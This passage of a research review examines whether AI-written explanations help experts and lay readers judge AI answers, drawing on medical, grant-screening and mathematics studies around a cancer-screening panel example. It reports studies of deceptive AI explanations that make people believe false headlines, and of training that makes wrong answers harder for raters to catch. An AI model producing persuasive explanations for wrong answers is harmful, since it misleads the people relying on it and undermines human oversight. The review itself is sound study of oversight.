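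Readers responded when an explanation admitted doubt. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write versions of their explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, and in those cases readers were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But this did not lead to better answers. When participants chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Readers may correctly sense that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one.

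In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when AI models stood in for human readers. Explanations of energy forecasts made these AI judges more confident but no more accurate, and the presence of text seemed to matter more than its content. AI judges may not react as people do, so this only weakly supports the human results.

### Explanations for false claims

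In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested how much more a wrong verdict sways people when it comes with a bad explanation. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. About half the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the labels, and others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model.

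A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation moved beliefs a further 0.32 and 0.72 points in the wrong direction. The label therefore caused most of the shift, but the explanation increased it by nearly half.

Danry and colleagues also found that explanations for wrong labels changed people's ratings more than explanations for right labels did. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility, which doesn't require falsehoods to be especially persuasive, is that people's first guesses were better than chance. Right labels would then mostly confirm what people already thought, leaving less to change.

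People were sometimes less convinced by explanations that were not logically valid. For example, an AI might support the claim that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change with an accurate description of how factories freeze-dry vaccines, which does nothing to establish the claim. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, an earlier version of the study, report that people believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanations were invalid than when they were valid. Adding an explanation to a bare label raised belief by about the same amount, so an invalid explanation may have been little more convincing than the label alone.

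This suggests that ordinary readers can notice when reasons don't support a conclusion, even if they can't check the reasons. That is useful for the specialist, who can ask whether the AI's cost figures would justify ending the programme if they were correct. But the result comes from only 28 headlines, each with one explanation for the wrong label, and there was no clear effect for true headlines. A capable modern model would also make fewer obvious logical slips than GPT-3, and a valid argument can still rest on premises that the reader can't check.

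Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic more highly were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when the AI explained why it was supposedly true. These self-ratings may measure overconfidence rather than expertise. Even so, overconfidence is a danger for experts working in a neighbouring field, where they know enough of the vocabulary to feel knowledgeable.

### Where explanations helped

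Explanations sometimes help people a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Each student saw its answers in one of four formats, with 20 students per format.

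| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 percentage points, and only the students who read them did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. When the AI was wrong, these students found the right answer only 47.5% of the time, so they accepted at most 52.5% of its wrong answers. They were therefore at least 1.7 times as likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right as when it was wrong, a higher likelihood ratio than in any of Palod and colleagues' groups.

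A likely reason is that an LSAT logic question contains everything needed to answer it. If the AI claims that the author of the passage assumes something, the student can reread the short passage and check. An explanation for a wrong option has to misdescribe the passage or draw a bad inference from it, and the student can find either mistake. The specialist, however, can't check an estimate of treatment costs by rereading the AI's argument. She would have to look up the source, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that few people open the sources that AI systems link to.

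This can't be the whole reason, because Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit with visual puzzles, which also contain everything needed to solve them. People had to infer the missing panel in a grid of shapes. Seeing the AI's answer roughly doubled accuracy from 24.6%, but adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no clear difference. In a separate experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing its explanation afterwards barely changed accuracy (48.8%) but made people more confident.

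Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to match a verbal explanation to a pattern of shapes, whereas a logic question and its explanation are both in words. The explanations of the shapes may also have been worse, because they came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes struggled to count the shapes. The two studies differed in too many ways to isolate a cause, but they suggest that being able to check an explanation isn't enough if checking is hard.

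An explanation's effect also depends on how much the reader already knows. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 mathematically able undergraduates judge AI answers to competition problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the AI's working. They could mostly check the answers themselves, so the working could add little.

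Palod and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. On problems that participants said they already knew how to solve, the group that saw only the answer was right 80.0% of the time, and no other group did better. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, accuracy rose from 47.4% with the answer alone to 64.0% with the two-sided text and about 61% with the trace or the one-sided rationale. On problems they couldn't solve, the best format raised accuracy from 46.7% to 58.9%. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense, because an explanation should help most when readers can recognise a good step that they wouldn't have found themselves.

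The same explanation can therefore help one panel member judge the AI's answer and merely persuade another. A health economist could check the AI's cost model line by line and perhaps find a mistake. The specialist might find the model just as clear but learn almost nothing from that clarity about whether it is right. The panel should therefore give more weight to the economist's judgement of the cost model than to a vote of the whole panel.

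### Signs of error that readers may miss

Explanations of wrong answers may differ from explanations of right ones in ways that readers don't notice. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek R1 label more than 100,000 short texts (film reviews, news items and descriptions of things such as albums and companies) and explain each label. Patil also trained a simple classifier that gives every word a visible weight for or against each label. Patil used these weights to find up to five words in each text that most strongly supported a label and up to five that most strongly contradicted it, then counted how many of them appeared in R1's explanation.

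| Texts | Contrary words cited when R1 was right | Contrary words cited when R1 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of things | 12.0% | 21.1% |
| News items | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 13.0% | 19.8% |

Explanations of wrong labels also cited fewer words that supported the label. If R1 labels a mostly negative review positive, its explanation is more likely to mention a word that doesn't fit the label, such as "tedious". An attentive reader could treat that as a warning that the label may be wrong.

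These figures also have a less interesting interpretation. Parts of Patil's description define contrary words as those that contradict R1's label, but the detailed account of the method defines them as those that contradict the simple classifier's label. The classifier will often be right when R1 is wrong. In those cases, a "contrary" word may support R1's mistaken label, so it is unsurprising that R1 cites it. The reader would then see an explanation that fits its label. The finding would still help someone who ran a second classifier as a check, but not someone who only read the text.

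Patil also did not test whether people notice the pattern, and it may not apply to arguments about policy. A good case for ending a screening programme should mention the deaths that screening prevents, so contrary evidence in the AI's explanation could be a sign of honesty rather than error. The panel would do better to ask whether the explanation answers the contrary evidence it cites.

Training can also make errors harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues tracked two small models through successive stages of training, using other AI models as raters. They looked at school arithmetic problems where a rater had accepted a wrong answer after seeing only the answer. When raters also saw one model's explanations from an early stage of training, they caught 71.7% of these errors. After the next stage, which trained the model to favour the kind of answer that raters prefer, they caught 60.2%. Zhu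 and colleagues suggest that the training made all explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

They also compared seven models and found that the more accurate ones tended to give explanations less useful for spotting mistakes. This may only be because better models make their remaining mistakes on harder questions, where anyone would struggle to spot them, although scoring easy and hard cases separately partly corrects for this. If the pattern holds for human readers, the experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 probably understate how hard it is to spot a current model's mistakes from its explanations.

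## How experts respond when the explained answer is wrong

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes two ways a novice can learn from the arguments of two specialists who disagree. In direct justification, the novice accepts a conclusion after seeing that the premises are true and support it. In indirect justification, the novice can't judge the premises but infers from how well a specialist argues that the specialist knows the subject. Goldman imagines a debate in which one specialist has an answer to every point and the other has none. The novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but can still take them as some evidence that the first specialist has greater expertise.

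Goldman thinks that quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Neither sign is strong evidence of an AI's expertise, because an AI replies fluently to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not it is right. A panel member who argues with it will usually run out of objections or time first. If the cancer specialist concludes from this that the AI knows more about screening than she does, she is judging it as a novice would.

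An expert can also assess another expert by comparing the other's claims with her own opinions about the subject, a method Goldman takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. When an AI disagrees with her, this is partly circular, because the AI disputes her opinion on the main question. But she can still check whether the AI describes the main trials correctly, and then judge directly whether they support its advice. Experiments in which the AI's answer is wrong can show whether experts do this in practice.

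### Lay people and family doctors

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. The 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the details. An image classifier diagnosed photographs of skin. Participants saw either its prediction and confidence alone or the prediction with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation. The researchers gave the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, to OpenAI's GPT-4V and had it write the explanations, so all the written explanations were post-hoc rationales.

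The lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly.

| Shown with the photograph | Change in lay accuracy when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
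| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong, so it helps lay people on average only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in the experiment was well above that threshold, but an AI with a 20% chance of being right, as the specialist estimates, would be below it. The extra loss of 6.5 points could by itself be due to chance, but the combined pattern of larger gains and larger losses probably isn't.

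The physicians had a harder task, which was to name the disease in each photograph with up to three guesses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Wrong advice changed the accuracy of their first guess by no more than about 2 points in any format. The written explanation didn't improve their accuracy more than the bare prediction did. First-guess accuracy rose 17.7 points with the written explanation and 25.8 points with the bare prediction, a difference that could be due to chance.

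Xu and colleagues describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall". In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This account is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it.

Without the AI, the physicians' first guess was right only 11.5% of the time. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't lower accuracy, so the physicians could have followed the AI's mistakes quite often without a noticeable drop in their results. The lay people started at 69.7%, so following the AI's mistakes could have lowered their accuracy far more.

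The numbers are also small. Only physicians who answered before seeing the AI had an unaided answer to compare, which leaves about 19 people per format. Each saw two or three wrong predictions, making roughly 48 judgements per format. At 11.5% accuracy, they would have got five or six of those right by themselves. If wrong advice had reduced their right answers by the same proportion as it did for the lay people, they would have lost about two per format.

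Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, which removes task difficulty as a difference between the groups. They call a person deferential who got at least some answers right when the AI was right but none when it was wrong. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential people was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among people who knew more about skin disease.

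However, this measure partly reflects diagnostic skill. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would still miss all of the AI's two or three mistakes about 74% of the time, and would therefore look deferential. Better diagnosticians would look more independent even if they followed the AI just as often.

With the AI's help, the physicians' first guess was right 33% of the time. Copying the AI would have made it right nearly 80% of the time, so they were not doing that. They seem to have put the AI's diagnosis first in only about four in ten of the cases where it was right, although they often listed it second or third. People who reject that much good advice will also reject a lot of bad advice, without being any better at telling the two apart.

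The written explanations may also have helped physicians judge when their own diagnoses were reliable. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without any AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Knowing when to doubt a diagnosis helps a doctor decide whether to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

### Whether explanations help specialists catch errors

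Radiologists make a better test because they are good at the task without help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* image quiz. The radiologists averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and wrote their diagnoses in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a step-by-step explanation, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each.

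Radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the short answer. Neither the short answer nor the ranked list clearly improved accuracy over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists find and correct the AI's mistakes. If so, radiologists who read the reasoning should have followed the AI's wrong diagnoses less often.

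| Format | Right diagnosis followed, correct explanation | Right diagnosis followed, incorrect explanation | Wrong diagnosis followed, correct explanation | Wrong diagnosis followed, incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | no such cases | 30.4% |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

Radiologists followed 30.4% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when given the step-by-step explanation and 25.0% to 30.6% when given the short answer. Step-by-step reasoning looks good at preventing errors only when compared with the ranked list.

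With the step-by-step format, radiologists followed the AI's right diagnoses slightly more often when the explanation was incorrect (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). If they had been checking the reasoning, mistakes in it should have made them more hesitant. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from the scan and paid little attention to the reasons. Judging the answer directly in this way would be sensible, but the explanation would have contributed little to their decision.

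Part of the 7.2-point advantage over the short answer arose because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases rather than 75%, a difference of one case in 20. Since radiologists followed over 90% of right diagnoses in the step-by-step format, one extra right diagnosis could have raised their accuracy by between 1 and 5 points, depending on how many would have solved that case anyway. The advantage is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 14.2 points.

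Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In a regression that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the step-by-step format still did better. But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the short answer. They point out that this second check discards cases where AI help made the most difference. The experiment does not establish whether the explanation had any effect beyond that of the better answer it came with.

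The ranked list did worst by this measure. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses feels complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. The list also put a wrong diagnosis first in seven of the 20 cases, while the other formats gave four or five wrong answers, so some of the extra cases may have been harder. Even so, expertise alone can't explain why radiologists in the other two AI groups resisted most wrong answers, because the researchers assigned formats at random and the radiologists who saw the list accepted most of its wrong answers.

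Radiologists given either the short answer or the step-by-step explanation were about three times as likely to follow a right diagnosis as a wrong one. Their reactions were better evidence of whether the AI was right than lay readers' reactions to exam answers they couldn't check. If the cancer specialist could judge screening policy as well as these radiologists judged scans, being convinced should raise her belief in the AI's advice from 20% to about 43%. She probably can't, because a radiologist can look at the scan, but nobody can observe the effects of a policy that a country hasn't tried.

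Explanations in a specialist's own terms may help a little more. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason as well, a modest gain of 2.8 points. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An earlier study of this approach, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system, though more trust is good only if the system is reliable.

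### Judgements without an answer key

A screening panel's work is more like selecting grant proposals than making a diagnosis. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals from a global health competition. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

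Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendations, especially its recommendations to reject. AI help led to better screening than unaided work, with or without rationales. The rationales made evaluators comply more often but did not improve screening further. Lane and colleagues also report signs that the rationales may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

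"Quality" here means agreement with expert opinion, because nobody knows which of the rejected ventures would have succeeded. An AI that shared the experts' blind spots would therefore score well. Grading the cancer panel's decisions by asking other oncologists would have the same problem.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, classes 72 of the 228 evaluators as experts because they were employees, sponsors or reviewers of the programme. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed the AI. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, evaluators followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. The effect was similar for experts and non-experts.

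These experts knew the programme and its standards but weren't necessarily specialists in each proposal's technology, so the result doesn't contradict the studies of doctors. It suggests that experience of judging proposals gives little protection when an explanation concerns taste or priorities. The panel's oncologists may be in a similar position when the AI argues that 12 overtreated patients outweigh 2 prevented deaths.

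Lane and colleagues changed how they presented the experiment across versions of their paper. The first title was a question about an advantage, and the latest describes a paradox in which explanations meant to strengthen human oversight increase reliance on the AI. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, which summarises the first version, treats the AI-assisted evaluators' stricter decisions as rigour and calls the explained recommendations particularly effective. But evaluators could follow the AI more often for good or bad reasons, and the later finding that quality did not improve favours the bad ones.

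The latest version attributes the extra compliance to rationales that were persuasive and consistent across criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that evaluators used coherence as a shortcut for deciding. This resembles Goldman's indirect justification, except that a language model can very easily produce a coherent rationale whether or not its judgement is good.

### What seems to protect experts

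Knowledge of the field protects experts most directly. The explanations in Xu and colleagues' cases mostly cited ambiguous features as if they were conclusive, and rarely invented any. In one case, the AI wrongly diagnosed an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that one half of the mole did not match the other. A lay person who has just learned that melanomas are asymmetrical will find this convincing, but a dermatologist also knows how often harmless moles are asymmetrical, which the explanation doesn't mention.

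The cancer specialist could use similar knowledge to question the AI's figure of 12 overtreated patients. If she knows that estimates of overtreatment vary widely between trials and depend on the length of follow-up, she will ask which trial the figure comes from, which a reader without this background has no reason to do.

Forming a hypothesis first also helps, because it gives the expert something to compare with the AI's answer. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians who saw the AI first deferred to it more, with the largest increase, 19 points, among those given written explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* calls this the weak point in the firewall. But with about 19 physicians in each group, 19 points is only about four people, and after adjustment for the physicians' characteristics the difference could easily be chance. Physicians were about equally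 accurate whether or not they saw the AI first.

Other research favours showing the AI's advice early. Spitzer and colleagues cite work on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. The two findings are compatible because a doctor without a hypothesis is easier to influence, whether the software is right or wrong. The best order therefore depends on how often the AI is right in the cases at hand.

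Experts have a stronger reason to answer first when the AI's conclusion differs from the one they would reach themselves. If panel members read the AI's case for ending the programme before forming a view, they may adopt its conclusion without realising that they would have disagreed, and the panel would then never examine the disagreement. Members who write down their verdicts beforehand can at least see where they differ from the AI.

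Experts could also record their estimates of the premises. A specialist who has written that screening prevents about 4 deaths per 1,000 people will notice if the AI's figure is 2. If she has written only "keep the programme", she may accept the AI's figure and then have no grounds for rejecting its conclusion.

Careful thinking may also offer some protection. Xu and colleagues gave their physicians short riddles. For example, if a patch of mould doubles daily and covers a whole loaf in 40 days, how long does it take to cover half? The answer is 39 days, but 20 comes to mind first. Physicians who solved more of these riddles were less likely to be deferential. In the earlier version of Lane and colleagues' study, evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for rejection were more likely to overrule it, particularly when it gave a rationale. Looking closely may have led them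 to overrule the AI, but they may have looked closely because they already doubted it.

### When the protection should fail

An expert who has already formed a hypothesis is harder to convince, which protects her from wrong advice but also makes her more likely to reject right advice. Most of the experiments used an answer key to determine who was mistaken. When an AI disagrees with a whole field, the field may be mistaken, and the expert's training would then have taught her both the wrong hypothesis and the objections that defend it. Her resistance would look exactly like the resilience that Xu and colleagues admire. Asking colleagues wouldn't help much if they had learned from the same textbooks. Goldman illustrates this problem with a guru whose many followers add no independent support to the guru's opinion.

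Knowledge of the field also helps less as AI systems overtake experts. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) reports that human experts with doctorates score roughly 65% on GPQA, a test of advanced physics, chemistry and biology, while the leading model scores about 94%. The Forum acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is large. If the expert and the model make mistakes independently, then when only one of them is right, it is the model about 89% of the time.

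Suppose an expert reviews 100 such disagreements and is as discerning as the radiologists who read step-by-step explanations. The model is right in 89 of them, and she wrongly rejects about 8% of those answers, or 7. It is wrong in the other 11, and she correctly rejects about 70% of those, or 8. Nearly half of her rejections would be mistakes, even though she is good at judging explanations. She would do only slightly better than if she accepted every answer.

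The cancer panel has no such accuracy figures for screening policy, but the calculation shows that experts must get better at telling wrong answers from right ones as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find among more right answers. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot than those in these experiments, because the experiments used models well behind the leading ones of late 2026 (GPT-4V for Xu and colleagues, and GPT-4 for Spitzer and colleagues and for Lane and colleagues).

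Experts may also stop checking the AI's answers closely. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as an AI becomes more reliable, organisations will find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to check it. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 200 answers has little reason to read the next one closely. Disagreement helps here because it prompts the expert to check the answer, provided that she has a view of her own.

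Experts may be less likely to reject a wrong but persuasive explanation in future. The World Economic Forum warns that reviewers lose first-hand command of work that an AI takes over. A specialist on a screening panel today learned to read trials by working through them herself. A successor who has only read AI summaries might have the same post and qualifications, but she would have fewer facts and hypotheses of her own to set against a persuasive case for ending the screening programme.

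## Which parts of an explanation an expert can check

An expert who can't trust her overall impression of an AI's case can still test parts of it. Some tests give the same result no matter who runs them, so they don't depend on how well the AI writes or the expert reads. These tests are most advanced in mathematics, where AI systems settled several famous problems in 2026.

### A formula that anyone can test

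The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so no two inputs give the same output. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample, a map on three numbers that he had found with the AI model Claude Fable.

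The mathematician Terence Tao explains how to check the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The map's Jacobian determinant has to be constant, and a short calculation gives −2. At least two inputs also have to share an output, and three do: (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2). For example, the third number in the output for an input (*a*, *b*, *c*) is 2*a* − 3*a*²*b* − *a*³*c*. This is 0 for all three inputs; for the second, the calculation is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2.

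Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification", but finding the map was much harder. The determinant of a typical map of this kind has 1,329 coefficients that would all have to vanish, and a polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. An expert checking a proposed counterexample has to test only one map instead of searching through a huge number of them.

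Persuasion played almost no part in showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false. Alpöge announced the result in a casual one-line post, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes as its title. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI gave no explanation, and they could not explain the coefficients of its map themselves. Mathematicians worked out a geometric account only afterwards. The lack of an explanation did not delay the check, which takes a few lines of code in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*.

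By contrast, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude about the conjecture a couple of days after the discovery. Claude politely rejected the premise of the question and replied that nobody had found a counterexample. This answer was wrong despite being well written, and the correct formula had come with no explanation.

### A proof that needs expert readers

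The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points in which the number grows at least as fast as *n* to the power 1 + ε, where ε is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive ε is enough to disprove the conjecture.

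This conclusion contradicted most experts, who believed Erdős. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, had never thought of trying to disprove the conjecture. He had been "too convinced by a story that turned out to be incorrect", in which the proof of a related conjecture made this one likely to be true as well. This plausible argument had misled the experts, who were corrected by an argument they could check.

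Some of the nine checked the proof in more depth than others. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the relevant number theory, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Gowers writes that he lacks the background for a detailed assessment, so he accepts the proof partly because of what his colleagues told him. Victor Wang, another of the nine, says the check went fairly smoothly because the complete argument fits in a few pages. People might have been less willing to check a longer argument in detail, and a flaw in it would have been easier to miss.

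Persuasion matters more here than with the Jacobian counterexample, because a human reader can miss a gap in a proof. Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to find a correct one. She adds that this success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She also thinks a similar group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one. On that view, the problem was hard partly because hardly anyone had reason to look.

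### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker such as Lean is a program that tests whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. A person or an AI must first translate the proof into code. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook's estimate relies on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as long to translate as a page of a textbook. A reader of Cook's post put the computing cost at $1 million to $2 million, about the cost of 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time, so the saving in money may be closer to tenfold.

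A proof checked in Lean can settle a question before any human has followed it. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude of VP ≠ VNP, which means that some polynomials are easy to define but impossible to calculate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper is 70 pages long and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines. According to the project, no human mathematician had checked the proof. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) observes that mathematicians now use Lean to claim a theorem before they write it up in a way others can understand. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, held back a result because Lean had not finished checking it.

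Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Readers of Computational Complexity point out that a wrongly coded statement is more likely than a bug in Lean. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, also warns about the translation between code and human concepts.

Lean's standard library treats any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose someone defines an acceptable screening programme as one that overtreats fewer than 10 people for each death it prevents. A programme that overtreats 12 people and prevents no deaths would be acceptable, because Lean counts 12/0 as 0. Because of this small slip in the definition, a theorem about acceptable programmes could pass every check and still be useless to a health service.

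Authors can also add assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The P versus NP problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mintpath, in *p-neq-np-lean*, announces a machine-verified proof that they can't, with two added assumptions, while another project announces one that they can. At least one of these proofs must depend on a false assumption or a formal statement that doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

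People therefore still have to read the final statement, the definitions it uses and any added assumptions. These may fill only a few pages even when the proof has tens of thousands of lines, so an expert can check many more results than she could if she had to read every proof in full.

### Checks outside mathematics

The cancer panel can't check most of the AI's case mechanically, as Lean checks a proof. The AI states only a few claims in its rationale, but its advice to end the programme also depends on several unstated ones. The table sorts the claims from easiest to hardest to check, with rough guesses at the cost of checking each.

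| Kind of claim | In the screening case | Cost of a check | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | The programme overtreats 6 people for each death it prevents | Seconds | The result follows from the inputs |
| Citation | A published trial reports 2 deaths prevented and 12 people overtreated | Minutes | The source exists and contains the figures |
| Data analysis | The trial's records support those figures | Weeks, plus access to the records | Other analysts get similar results from the same data |
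| Prediction | After the programme ends, there will be no more than 2 extra deaths per 1,000 people | Ten years or more | The forecast came true once |
| Causal judgement | Screening has the same effects with today's treatments | A large new trial, if anyone is willing to run one | The average effect on people like those in the trial |
| Weighting | 12 cases of overtreatment outweigh 2 deaths | No amount of data is enough | At most, that the AI weighs similar cases consistently |

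An explanation can pass each of these checks and still mislead. A correct calculation may combine figures that aren't comparable, such as deaths prevented over 10 years and overtreatment over a lifetime.

A genuine citation can still mislead if the AI leaves out contrary trials. Wood notes a similar omission in mathematics, where the AI's paper on unit distances didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. A reader who checked every source in its reference list would not have discovered this. To find a missing source, the panel needs someone who already knows the field or has time to search it.

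An expert who repeats an analysis can get the same misleading figure. Screening finds cancers early, so at first a screened group has more diagnoses than an unscreened group even if nobody is overdiagnosed. Suppose the screened group has 20 more diagnoses per 1,000 people after five years, but only 8 more after fifteen, because many of the unscreened group's cancers have been diagnosed by then. An AI that counted all 20 as overdiagnosis would more than double the real figure, but any statistician who repeated the five-year analysis would also get 20.

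A successful prediction is evidence for the AI only if its opponents predicted something else. The AI might forecast that cancer diagnoses will fall in the year after the screening programme ends, but the oncologists would forecast the same, since screening finds cancers that would otherwise be found later or never. The fall would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1. The two sides disagree about whether avoiding overtreatment is worth any extra deaths, which would take many years to appear.

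Causal judgements are harder still to check because they concern what would happen under different conditions. Suppose the best trials are from the 1980s and doctors can now cure more of the cancers they find late. Screening may then prevent fewer deaths than it did in the trials. An AI could report the trials and the better treatments accurately and still badly misjudge how much the benefit has shrunk. The specialist can check both facts in an afternoon, but they won't tell her how much smaller the benefit is now.

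Patients could tell the panel how they would weigh overtreatment against death, but people who agree about what patients prefer can still disagree about what a health service should do.

### Which claim carries the conclusion

The panel can find which claim matters most by asking how wrong each would have to be to reverse the advice. On the AI's figures, ending the programme is right if preventing one death is worth less than avoiding 6 cases of overtreatment.

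A panel member who thinks one death is as bad as 50 cases of overtreatment would keep the programme even if the AI's figure for deaths was exactly right and 99 people were actually overtreated. A member who thinks one death is as bad as 2 cases would end the programme unless screening prevented at least 6 deaths per 1,000 people. Checking the AI's figures is unlikely to change either member's mind, because their decisions depend on how they weigh deaths against overtreatment.

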